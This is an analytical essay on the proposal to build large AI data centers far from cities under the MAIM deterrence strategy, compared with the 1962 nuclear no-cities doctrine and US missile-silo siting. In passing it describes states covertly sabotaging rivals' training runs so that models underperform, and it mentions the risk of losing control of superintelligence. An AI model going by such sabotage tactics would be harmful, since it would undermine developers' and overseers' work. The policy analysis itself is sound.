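# Siting AI data centers away from cities to limit civilian harm

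## What is being proposed, and why would a state attack a data center?

Remote siting of AI data centers means building them far from population centers. Some writers on AI and national security recommend it for the largest sites, so that one could be attacked without killing people who live nearby. The recommendation is part of a larger plan to deter a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of Scale AI) published the plan in March 2025 in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, rival states threaten to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and data centers are among the targets.

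### AI data centers

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, defines one as one or more buildings that are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), share an owner or operator, and run chips specialized for AI. Companies use these chips mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by running calculations over a large body of text and other data until the model has learned the patterns in it. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run took around 10^26 calculations (1 followed by 26 zeros). If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, which takes roughly 100 trillion calculations per answer.

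The same site can do both. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* points out that an operator can also divide a site among several customers. A big campus therefore isn't necessarily being used for one big model. An outsider can see the buildings without knowing who is using the chips or for what.

AI data centers are hard to hide because they give off so much heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack a little over two meters tall can hold 72 AI chips and draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid carries the heat out of the building to chillers or cooling towers, which have to stand in the open air, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI says low-resolution images arrive roughly every three days, weather permitting. Analysts can estimate a site's power capacity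 from the cooling equipment alone. The International Energy Agency (IEA) does its own satellite tracking and reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months.

They are also very expensive. The largest by power in Epoch AI's current data is Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computing hardware has a capacity of 1,246 megawatts, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost around $55 billion.

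It is less certain how long a destroyed data center would take to replace. Builders of the sites in Epoch AI's 2025 data took, or expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. Rebuilding could be faster, because a wrecked site would still have its land and perhaps its permits, but it could also be delayed if the attack destroyed the parts with the longest waiting lists. A data center cannot connect to the grid without a transformer, and buyers wait up to four years for a large one, twice as long as in 2021, according to an industry survey in the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, reports a Johns Hopkins University forecast of acute US shortages of such equipment by 2030. A company that generates its own power would also face a long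 wait if it lost its gas turbines, since new orders now face delivery in 2032, as Robb (2026) notes in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*. Some companies have built faster than usual, and xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus cluster, which was much smaller than these sites, in 122 days. Still, a state that disabled a rival's largest site could reasonably expect to set the rival back by months, and possibly years.

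### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state might attack a rival's data center to stop the rival from building superintelligence there. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's security, including its own, if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

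Hendrycks explained the military concern in a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. A state with superintelligence might find a way to track its rival's missile submarines, or build missile defenses good enough to stop retaliation, leaving the rival without a working deterrent. A government could worry about this without being sure of any particular breakthrough, as long as it thought weapons research might still produce surprises.

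Speed makes the worry more urgent. Hendrycks asked listeners to imagine a company with about 200 researchers that trains an AI able to do their work, then runs 100,000 copies of it at a hundred times human speed. The MAIM proposal uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems carry out with full autonomy, and this is the activity it is most intended to deter. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) cites projections that a recursion would need months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to interfere.

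The name MAIM deliberately echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Mutual Assured Destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals sabotage a project before it succeeds. The prospect of spending tens of billions of dollars on a project that rivals will then ruin is supposed to deter a government. An attack under MAIM could therefore come in peacetime, against a commercial building with civilian staff, because of what its owner might be about to achieve.

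Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe possible sabotage as a ladder of escalation, in a passage that the trade publication Data Center Dynamics quotes at length. The lowest rung is espionage, which states use to learn how far their rivals have progressed. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a training run so that the model performs poorly and its developers may never learn why. Above that are overt cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant. The top rung is kinetic attack, meaning physical force such as a missile or a drone. They write that "some leaders may contemplate" kinetic attacks if the lower rungs fail, but that such attacks are "likely unnecessary". In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called them "pretty needless", saying that a state could disable the surrounding power plant instead.

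The idea of striking data centers is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under his proposal, a group of states would enforce an agreement. MAIM can start without one because each state acts on its own fear of the others, although its proponents hope that deterrence will later lead to inspections and treaties.

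In March 2025 Hendrycks cautioned that this described where the world might end up, and that Chinese officials were not yet discussing it. Some critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. The siting advice doesn't depend on that dispute, because if states might attack data centers for any reason, it matters who lives nearby.

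### The siting passage

The paper's siting advice is very brief, though it would have large consequences for construction. Near the start, the paper lists "placement of AI infrastructure far from population centers" among measures for keeping MAIM stable, alongside clear escalation ladders and transparency about data centers. A short paragraph later in the paper notes that the nuclear superpowers put missile silos and command facilities far from large population centers, a principle it calls city avoidance. The paper concludes by analogy that large AI data centers belong in remote areas, where an attack would not harm cities.

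The proposal gives no minimum distance, so a developer could not tell from it whether thirty kilometers from a big city is far enough, or whether a town of 5,000 people beside the fence rules a site out. It also doesn't say how big a "large" data center is, and the sites that Epoch AI tracks range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. It doesn't estimate the cost of building in remote places or name any company, regulator or treaty body that would have to act. Nor does it distinguish data centers by use, so the advice applies as much to a campus that only runs models to answer users' questions as to one that trains the most advanced models.

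The advice could serve two aims, and readers differ on which one they see in it. The first is to reduce deaths in an attack. Data Center Dynamics described remote locations as a means to "minimize collateral damage", and a guest commentator in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) summarized the idea as building in rural areas where states could target the sites "without civilian casualties". The second is to reduce pressure to escalate after an attack. The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organization, said in its newsletter that the purpose of building away from cities was to keep attacks from growing into broader conflicts.

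Hendrycks gave two reasons when Frazier asked why data centers should leave urban areas. He wanted to keep sabotage of AI from killing people and to reduce what he called its "escalation potential". For example, he said that disabling a power plant that supplies both a data center and cities "would be much more irritating".

The aims of limiting deaths and avoiding escalation overlap, since civilian deaths are a strong reason to retaliate, but a site can serve one without serving the other. If a remote campus draws its electricity from the same plant as a city 200 kilometers away, a missile that hit the campus would kill few people or none outside the fence. But a cyberattack on the plant, which the authors think is far more likely than a missile, would black out the city and put its government under pressure to respond. If a campus on the edge of a city has its own power plant, a cyberattack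 on that plant would leave the city's lights on, while a missile would endanger the neighbors. Distance from homes helps limit deaths, but a separate power supply may matter more for avoiding escalation as Hendrycks explained it, and the siting paragraph doesn't mention one.

Even an attack that killed nobody might escalate, because a state that had just lost $50 billion worth of machines and its hopes of leading in AI might well retaliate. Siting data centers away from cities can remove civilian deaths as a reason to escalate, but not the other reasons.

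The nuclear analogy also differs between the two accounts. In the paper, the owner of the targets avoids cities by putting silos and command posts in the countryside. In the interview, Hendrycks described the attacker avoiding cities by aiming weapons at military bases instead, which is closer to the no-cities doctrine that the United States announced in 1962. The difference matters in practice because an attacker can change its targets by changing its plans, whereas an owner has to decide where to build years before any attack and bears the cost even if none comes.

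When Hendrycks and Khoja restated MAIM's recommendations in September 2025, in reply to critics, they listed escalation ladders, talks about red lines, restraint in hardening AI projects against sabotage, and verification, but not remote siting. The omission suggests that they regard siting as a supplement to MAIM rather than an essential part of it, though it doesn't amount to a retraction.

### Why remoteness is not meant to protect the machines

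In the same paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against a government project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, that would race to superintelligence from a "desert compound". Although they advise building data centers in remote places, they doubt that the desert would provide the secrecy and safety such a project's supporters would hope for. Rivals could easily see the compound, and it would be vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that nobody can build a trillion-dollar data center in the desert unnoticed, because satellites would detect it, and that people would also notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state could not easily protect the machines from a conventional strike by putting them underground, because the sites are too big and give off too much heat.

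MAIM's proponents want each side's AI projects to remain "visible and vulnerable" to the other, because a state that could shield its project could also ignore the threat. They even advise against hardening projects in ways that a rival might read as a drastic escalation. Remote siting is compatible with this because it keeps bystanders out of danger while leaving the hardware exposed. A campus in the desert would be as easy to find and damage as one in a suburb. Because the siting advice is meant to protect people nearby, it should not be judged by whether it makes data centers safer.

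### Injury at the site and service harm

An attack on a data center can harm people both at the site and far from it. Injury at the site means death or physical harm to people in or around the buildings, from the attack itself or from the fires and debris that follow. Service harm means harm to civilians anywhere from losing computing, power or communications. For example, a household might lose electricity because it shared a power plant with the data center, or a hospital or business might lose software that ran on the data center's chips.

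Building a data center far from a city leaves fewer people within reach of a blast or fire. It does not protect the workers on site, and there can be thousands of them during construction. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Moving a data center away from a city may not reduce service harm at all. A user in New York who depends on a data center in Texas loses the same service whether it stands in a city or 100 kilometers outside one. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 kilometers from Texas to New York, while a language model takes around 10 seconds to write a typical answer of 1,000 words. Users barely notice the added delay, so companies can serve them from almost anywhere, including remote sites. The people who depend on a remote site may therefore live in any city in the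 country, or abroad. Ostrovsky puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly a billion in June 2026, though no single site serves them all.

Some services tolerate distance better than others. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* describes inference as driving construction in and near metropolitan areas, where connections are fast and delays short, while training goes to large, dense campuses. If that pattern holds, the training campuses are easier to move to the countryside, and they are also the ones a rival afraid of superintelligence would most want to stop. Attacking a campus used only for training would disrupt few outside users. But owners can switch chips between training and inference, or run both at once, and a rival may not know which it is hitting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see this danger and advise states to learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that merely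 serve consumers.

On every rung of the escalation ladder below kinetic attack, sabotage is directed at software, cooling or electricity, and the likely harm to civilians is loss of service. The authors expect states to stop on these rungs. If they are right, moving a data center away from a city would do little to prevent most of the civilian harm from MAIM, unless its owner also separates its power supply and its users' services from the machines a rival wants to disable.

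## Did nuclear strategists plan to spare cities?

In 1962 the United States announced that in a nuclear war it would try to destroy the enemy's weapons first and spare the enemy's cities, as long as the enemy spared American ones. This no-cities doctrine is the best-known case of city avoidance in nuclear strategy, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) invokes as a precedent for building AI data centers in remote places. The doctrine is therefore a fair test of that precedent. American planners did intend to spare cities at the start of a war, but they also held back enough weapons to destroy those cities later and relied on that threat to make the enemy show restraint too.

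### From RAND to Ann Arbor

When the Kennedy administration took office in January 1961, the US nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, gave a president almost no choices. It called for striking military and urban targets together, in what its planners called an "optimum mix". Stewart Alsop, the Washington editor of the *Saturday Evening Post*, told a Pentagon story about such plans in a December 1962 article now in the files of the CIA (1962). In the story, an Air Force general briefed a civilian analyst on how his bombers would reduce the Soviet Union to radioactive rubble within hours. The analyst replied that the general had no war plan, only "a sort of horrible spasm".

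Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, had been looking for an alternative to bombing cities since the early 1950s. Bernard Brodie was among the first of them to ask whether bombing cities at the start of a war would remove the means of ending it. William Kaufmann, a political scientist, developed the idea into a briefing that compared deaths from attacks on cities with deaths from attacks on military targets only. Robert McNamara heard the briefing soon after becoming secretary of defense, and Kaufmann later helped draft McNamara's speeches on the subject.

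McNamara first presented the policy to NATO ministers at a closed meeting in Athens in May 1962. The ministers' communiqué, which appears in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, promised allies more information about the role of nuclear weapons and did not mention cities. In June he gave an unclassified version at the University of Michigan's commencement. He told the graduates that the main aim in a nuclear war "should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population" (McNamara, 1962, *The No-Cities Doctrine*).

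McNamara had explained the reasoning to Kennedy the previous fall in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which requested missiles and bombers. If the Soviet Union launched a nuclear attack, he wrote, the United States would strike bomber bases, missile sites and other installations of the Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Besides punishing the attack, this would destroy bombers that could otherwise go on to hit cities such as Chicago. The United States would hold back a protected force able to destroy Soviet urban society "in a controlled and deliberate way". Missile submarines suited this role because the Soviet Union could not find them. Soviet leaders would then have to choose their next move while their own cities were still intact. They would lose those cities if they attacked American ones, and McNamara said in Ann Arbor that this gave them "the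 strongest imaginable incentive" to refrain.

The plan could work only if leaders on both sides survived. An American president, or a successor, had to come through the first attack with working communications, so the Pentagon built duplicate links that could still function after losing some parts. Soviet leaders had to notice, in the middle of a nuclear war, that the United States was sparing their cities, and they had to be able to hold back their own forces.

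McNamara hedged the commitment from the start. The Ann Arbor speech promised to spare cities only "to the extent feasible", and he told Alsop that the press had overplayed that part, since a strike on military targets alone was one of several options. The target list in the 1961 memorandum is harder to reconcile with a popular reading of "no cities", because it included 200 urban and industrial targets. McNamara gave these and 150 bomber bases the highest priority, meaning that the United States had to be surest of being able to destroy them. His damage estimates covered the 170 largest Soviet cities, which each had at least 90,000 people and together had about 50 million. The doctrine kept cities on the target list, but it changed when the United States would attack them and gave the Soviet government a way to prevent it.

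### Cities as hostages

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had also worked at RAND, gave the fullest account of why a government would spare a city while keeping a missile aimed at it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he compared the nuclear balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which rulers sent relatives to live at a rival's court as a guarantee that they would not attack. Long-range missiles put each population within the other government's reach without anyone having to move, so each government has reason not to attack.

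Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) extended the argument into war itself. A threat to hurt someone gives leverage only while the harm is still avoidable. A government that destroyed every enemy city in the first hour would kill tens of millions of people without doing much to stop the missiles and bombers already in use. It would then have nothing left to threaten, and the enemy would have no reason to stop. An intact city is therefore worth more to the attacker than a ruined one. Even an attacker with no humanitarian feeling would have reason to spare the residents, because their lives are useful in bargaining, but they would remain in danger for as long as the bargaining lasted.

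McNamara proposed to hold cities hostage while attacking missiles, and Schelling's account fits the first part of that doctrine better than the second. Holding each other's cities hostage is most stable when neither side can protect its own by disarming the other. Schelling observed that a weapon that can hurt people but can't damage the other side's missiles gives its owner no incentive to strike first.

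### Objections

Soviet and Western critics immediately saw the danger in that combination and asked whether the doctrine was really a plan for a first strike. Weapons that can destroy bombers and missiles on the ground are most useful before the enemy launches them. After a Soviet attack, many of the bases on McNamara's list would be partly empty.

McNamara told Alsop that he had meant "exactly the opposite". The United States had no reason to hurry, he said, because its forces could survive any surprise attack and still retaliate. Alsop added that even a first strike that knocked out nine tenths of the Soviet force would leave enough to destroy the major cities of Europe and America. The classified record mostly supports this account. In the 1961 memorandum, McNamara rejected a "full first strike capability" as likely to provoke an arms race and almost certainly infeasible, since the United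 States had no prospect of destroying missile submarines at sea in a sudden attack. But the suspicion had some basis. That September, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen had sent General Maxwell Taylor a study of nuclear planning, summarized in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), with an annex on a small surprise attack against Soviet intercontinental forces. Senior officials agreed two years later that a preemptive strike would be futile, but Soviet planners could not read the minutes of that discussion and could see only that American forces were growing and had military targets.

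The doctrine also needed Soviet cooperation, and Soviet military writers rejected it. *Military Strategy*, a standard Soviet text edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky and published in 1962, described simultaneous strikes on missile bases, industry and centers of government. McNamara partly agreed with the skeptics. He told Alsop that if the Soviet Union attacked in 1962, it would probably hit military targets and cities together, because it could not count on having anything left for a second strike. He expected restraint to become more likely once Soviet missiles were also safe from attack. Alsop summarized his view on the Soviet Union acquiring such a force as "the sooner, the better". This is consistent with Schelling, but it means McNamara announced the doctrine when he thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to follow it.

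Allies had a different complaint. Britain had its own nuclear weapons and France was building some, and McNamara had said in Ann Arbor that small independent forces were "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence" and not credible. He also wanted one authority to control every allied weapon, because the bargain would collapse if Britain fired at Moscow while the United States was sparing it. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's (1993) biography of McNamara, describes outrage in London and Paris at what looked like an attempt to take control of their weapons from them.

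Targeting missiles was also expensive, because it required more weapons whenever the enemy built more missiles. McNamara's memorandum listed 200 urban targets for both 1965 and 1967, while the estimated number of hardened Soviet missile sites, which would need a direct hit or a very near miss, rose from 200 to 500 in 1965 to between 400 and 1,100 in 1967. The armed services asked for 2,300 hardened Minuteman missiles by 1967, while McNamara recommended 900. Their proposals would have cost about $10 billion more than his in total over five years.

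His own calculations gave him reason to refuse. In the middle case for 1967, an American force that had absorbed a Soviet attack would destroy 94 percent of bomber bases but only 7 percent of hardened missile sites. The services' larger force would destroy 25 percent of the missile sites. Either force would destroy about 79 percent of urban industrial floor space. Counterforce, or aiming at military forces, could therefore limit damage while the Soviet Union depended on bombers, but much less once it had hardened its missiles.

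Many military targets were near people. Naval bases are usually in ports, so McNamara's estimates of civilian deaths had to include the effects of attacks on these bases on surrounding cities. Attacks on isolated bases also endangered civilians, because destroying a buried missile required a nuclear explosion at ground level, which throws radioactive debris into the air. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (February 1962) put American deaths at 56 million even if the attack was on military targets alone. Alsop found everyone at the Pentagon agreed that the doctrine made sense only with a large program of fallout shelters. The administration asked for substantial civil defense money, but Congress never approved it.

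### What changed in public and what stayed in the plans

McNamara soon backed away from sparing cities. The Lviv Center, a history institute in Ukraine, attributes the change to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but he had expressed doubts earlier. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to the administration's national security papers, McNamara wrote on a memorandum before the Ann Arbor speech that a worse "relative military position" after a nuclear war meant little to him when each side could destroy the other's civilization. In his next budget paper on strategic forces, in November 1962, he ranked counterforce below the ability to survive an attack and destroy Soviet urban society. Other officials had moved further from counterforce. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in February 1963 that military planners were "living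 in a total dreamland" if they thought the United States would win by killing 100 million Russians while losing 30 million Americans.

By the end of 1963 McNamara had a new standard, "assured destruction", which he defined as the ability to absorb a well-executed surprise attack and then destroy the Soviet government and military controls and a large percentage of the population and economy. He argued for it to Congress in February 1965 and to newspaper editors in San Francisco in September 1967. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara argued that the United States needed "an actual and a credible assured-destruction capability" to deter an attack.

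American war plans changed much less after 1962 than the speeches, which could suggest a shift from targeting weapons to targeting cities. SIOP-63, which took effect in the month of the Ann Arbor speech, broadly followed the priorities of McNamara's 1961 memorandum, and the guidance for the next year's plan was very similar. The 1963 paper that introduced assured destruction stated that the calculation was not "a reflection of our actual targeting doctrine in the event deterrence fails". The government used the calculation to judge how large a force was enough. Because the number of Soviet cities hardly changed, McNamara could also use it to argue against the services' requests. Damage limiting remained a second purpose. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a digest that draws on statements as late as January 1966, still said that American forces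 had to be able to destroy the enemy's capability to wage war.

Anyone using this history as a precedent should therefore separate what governments announced from what they prepared to do. Speeches promising to spare cities, or threatening to hit them, are weak evidence of where the weapons would have landed.

### A rule for the attacker and a rule for the builder

Hendrycks and colleagues use "city avoidance" to mean placing silos and command posts far from cities, and they cite no source for that practice. Many silos were in thinly populated areas, although planners chose the sites partly for other reasons. For McNamara and Kaufmann, sparing cities was a rule about what an attacker aims at, whereas the advice on data centers is about where the owner of a likely target builds.

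A targeting rule that spares cities works only if the attacker wants to spare them, has weapons accurate enough to do it, keeps control of those weapons under fire, and expects to gain something from restraint. A president could adopt or drop the rule in an afternoon. One of Alsop's sources said that the United States might attack the missile bases and leave Moscow alone, but that if the Soviet Union hit New York it would be "good-bye Moscow".

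A siting rule still requires some restraint from the attacker, though less. The attacker must want to destroy only the data centers, but it need not care about civilians, because a missile aimed at an isolated campus is unlikely to kill people in a city a hundred kilometers away. The rule also doesn't require the two sides to keep a bargain or communicate. If the attacker wants to kill civilians, or decides to hit power stations and ports as well, the location of the data centers does not protect people in cities from those attacks.

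The siting rule requires the defender to keep targets and people apart for as long as a site operates. A campus built in empty country may attract housing for its workers, then shops and a school, and no attacker's promise can prevent that. Enough of the sites must also be away from people. If a developer spreads one large project over five campuses and one is in a suburb, a rival that needs to stop all five will put the suburb at risk. A government may even prefer to have people nearby if it thinks they make an attack less likely.

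The two rules work best together. The planners of SIOP-63 seem to have understood this. Desmond Ball, a historian of nuclear targeting, later described a set of options in which they listed Soviet air defenses near cities separately from those elsewhere. A president could order an attack on the remote defenses and spare those near cities, but only where the Soviets had left some distance between a battery and a city. The United States could not have destroyed a naval base and spared the neighborhood around it.

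Siting has a practical advantage over targeting policy because anyone with satellite images can check where a data center stands and how many houses surround it. War plans are secret, so Soviet leaders had to take McNamara's word about targets, and the assured destruction speeches show how little such statements may reveal about the actual plans.

### What carries over to data centers

The incentive behind McNamara's doctrine also applies to sabotage of AI projects. A government that wants to stop a rival's training run without starting a wider war has good reason to avoid killing the rival's citizens.

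MAIM also relies on hostages in Schelling's sense. Each government threatens something its rival values, and the threat works only while that thing is intact and exposed. Here the main hostages are chips and buildings, which is much better than holding 50 million people hostage. But this leverage is easier to use up, because a government that destroys its rival's largest data center can't threaten it again and may have to threaten something else. The top of Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder includes attacks on many data centers and threats to "non-AI-related assets", which could again include cities.

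In one respect, the nuclear precedent understates how much distance can protect civilians, because a conventional strike on a data center produces no fallout. Even a nuclear attack that hit only missile silos could kill people hundreds of kilometers downwind. A conventional strike may cause fires and smoke and interrupt services far away, but its blast and debris endanger only the area around the site. Moving a data center away from a city should therefore protect its former neighbors much more reliably than moving a silo would.

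Data centers also can't be used to strike back, so an attacker has different reasons for hitting them. The first strikes under the no-cities doctrine were meant to destroy weapons that might otherwise kill Americans within hours. Destroying a data center doesn't save lives in that way. The victim still has all its missiles and bombers, and now has a new reason to retaliate. Under the MAIM proposal, ordinary nuclear deterrence is expected to continue in the background, and that deterrence would keep the retaliation within limits.

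On the other hand, a government that fears for its data center does not face the choice between launching and losing its weapons that makes vulnerable missiles so dangerous. It can wait. Waiting is harder for its rival, because the time left to stop a project runs out as the project gets closer to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this could tempt a state "to act before their window closes".

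McNamara could answer the charge of planning a first strike by saying that the United States would attack military targets only after the Soviet Union had attacked. He could therefore present sparing cities as restraint by a country already under nuclear attack. Proponents of MAIM can't make that argument, because an attack under MAIM would come before the rival had used force. A state that bombed a remote data center in peacetime would be starting the violence, and the victim's government might not give it much credit for choosing an empty place.

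McNamara's worry about independent nuclear forces applies even more strongly to MAIM. He wanted a single authority over NATO's weapons because one careless ally could ruin the bargain to spare cities. Under MAIM, a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival thinks the risk unacceptable, so several governments may each decide how much force to use and how much care to take. They would find it difficult to agree on a targeting rule and harder still to enforce one. Building a data center far from homes gives civilians some protection from all of these governments, including any that never agreed to a rule.

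## Whom did missile silos in the countryside protect, and whom did they endanger?

The United States put most of its missile silos in thinly populated country, which would have protected people in cities from the blast of an attack on the silos, but not from radioactive fallout carried downwind. It also exposed ranchers, small towns and Indian reservations on the northern plains to a new danger that they could do little to refuse. The Air Force saw an advantage in keeping silos away from large populations, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but other considerations usually mattered more.

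### How the Air Force chose its sites

Most of the silos held Minuteman missiles, which used solid fuel and could sit underground for long periods with little maintenance. By the end of 1967 the Air Force had 1,000 of them on alert in six areas across the north-central states.

According to *To Defend and Deter* (Lonnquest and Winkler, 1996), a history that the Defense Department sponsored, the Air Force chose launch sites by the missile's range and the distance to its target. It planned to base the first squadron at Vandenberg, on the California coast northwest of Los Angeles, but engineers found a flaw in the missile's first stage that cut its range from about 10,100 kilometers to 6,900, too short to reach the central Soviet Union over the North Pole. A redesign would have taken six months to a year, so the Air Force instead moved the first missiles to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana,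 almost 1,000 kilometers farther north.

Other official accounts do mention population. The National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites* says that the low population density around Malmstrom would limit civilian casualties in an accident or attack. It also mentions the region's existing roads and easily acquired public land. The Air Force had considered Georgia, Texas and Oklahoma until the missile's limited range led it to look farther north. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* lists distance from population centers third, after the short route over the pole and the extra warning time inland bases would have against missiles fired from submarines off the coasts.

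Empty land also gave the military room to space the silos far apart. Hallsell (2021), in *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*, explains that Army engineers had to put them roughly 6 to 14 kilometers apart so that a single ten-megaton warhead could not destroy two. Malmstrom's 150 silos and their control centers were spread over about 36,000 square kilometers, an area larger than Belgium. Geology and neighboring land uses further limited the choice of sites. When the rancher Vernon Taylor asked the Air Force to move a silo off his land, it answered that other spots were too close to a mine or to other silos, or lay on a geological fault.

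The MAIM paper's claim that the superpowers "intentionally" placed silos far from cities is partly right. American planners knew that fewer people would die if few lived near the silos, and they counted this in Montana's favor. But they don't seem to have treated it as a rule, since the first squadron would have gone to California if the missile's first stage had worked.

The paper makes the same claim about command facilities, but the claim is weaker there. Missile crews worked in underground control centers among the silos, but the most important command posts included the White House and the Pentagon, in Washington, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, outside Omaha, according to *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986). The Air Force also based nuclear bombers or their refueling aircraft outside Chicago, Phoenix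 and Sacramento. The Soviet Union had a silo field at Kozelsk, within about 250 kilometers of Moscow, which left the city safe from the blast of an attack on the silos but not from the fallout.

### The missiles around Tucson

The Air Force placed most of its Titan II missiles, which were larger than Minutemen, around existing air bases. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, the bases at Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock each received 18 missiles. In June 1960 the Arizona Daily Star reported that the Tucson sites would be 20 to 35 miles (32 to 56 kilometers) from the city.

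James McDonald, a physicist at the University of Arizona, led the Committee Against Ringing Tucson With Titans. Its members argued that the prevailing winds blew from west to east, so an attack on missiles west of the city would cover Tucson with lethal fallout. They wanted all the missiles east of the city. The local Air Force commander replied that the service had studied fallout thoroughly, and the Air Force built the ring of missiles around Tucson anyway.

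McDonald's objection was sound. A one-megaton explosion does its immediate damage within about 16 kilometers, so an accurate attack on the silos would have spared most of Tucson the blast. Exposure to fallout depended more on wind direction than on an extra ten or twenty kilometers of distance. But his remedy would have put whoever lived east of the missiles in the path of the fallout instead.

Most of Tucson welcomed the $80 million missile project. Phoenix Magazine's *Tucson's Titanic Warheads* cites a 1960 newspaper editorial expressing worry about what would happen to the city when the construction payrolls ended.

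### From the suburbs to the missile fields

A few years later, residents of other cities had more success. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant mainly to stop a small Chinese missile attack. (It is unrelated to the Sentinel missile now due to replace the Minuteman.) The Army planned interceptor bases near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other large cities.

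People in the suburbs objected to having nuclear warheads nearby. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, helped organize the opposition there, warning that an interceptor might explode by accident and that a base would give the Soviet Union another reason to target the area. The Nixon administration halted work on Sentinel in February 1969 and replaced it in March with Safeguard, which used much of the same equipment but would start by defending the Minuteman missile fields in Montana and North Dakota.

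Nixon had strategic reasons for the change. Soviet missiles were becoming a threat to the silos, and no system then available could have defended cities against a full Soviet attack. But the protests had also made the suburban sites politically difficult, and the plains sites met much less resistance. The Army finished only the North Dakota base and shut it down in 1976, within months of its completion.

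### Estimating the deaths from fallout

*Limited Nuclear War* (Drell and von Hippel, 1976) describes the fallout from a warhead exploding at the surface over a silo. The fireball would melt or vaporize thousands of tons of soil and rock, mix them with radioactive material from the bomb, and carry the mixture up to about 13 kilometers. The larger particles would come down within a day or so. If they took eight hours to fall in a wind of 32 kilometers an hour, they would land about 260 kilometers away on average.

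Drell and von Hippel analyzed a hypothetical attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, with two one-megaton warheads exploding on the ground at each silo. In a moderate wind, the zone in which at least half the people indoors would die would reach across Illinois to the Indiana border. In a wind three times as fast, it would reach Virginia.

Official estimates of how many people would die in an attack on the silos rose steeply once outsiders examined them. In March 1974 senators asked James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, what he meant by a limited attack that caused "relatively few" casualties, and he gave a figure of 15,000 to 25,000. That September he returned with computer calculations that put civilian deaths at about 800,000 if the Soviet Union aimed a one-megaton warhead at each of the 1,054 US silos, assuming that people had good shelters and used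 them.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, to review these figures. The office's panel, which included Drell, concluded that they were much too low because the Pentagon had assumed, implausibly, that the Soviet Union would launch an attack poorly designed to destroy missiles and that Americans would find shelters stocked for 30 days.

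In July 1975, the Pentagon revised its calculations and estimated that attacking each silo with two 550-kiloton warheads, one exploding in the air and one at the surface, would kill 5.6 million people and destroy only 42 percent of the silos. Using two three-megaton warheads per silo would kill 18.3 million and destroy 80 percent, leaving more than 200 missiles. Drell and von Hippel concluded that an attack could not both be militarily useful and cause few civilian deaths.

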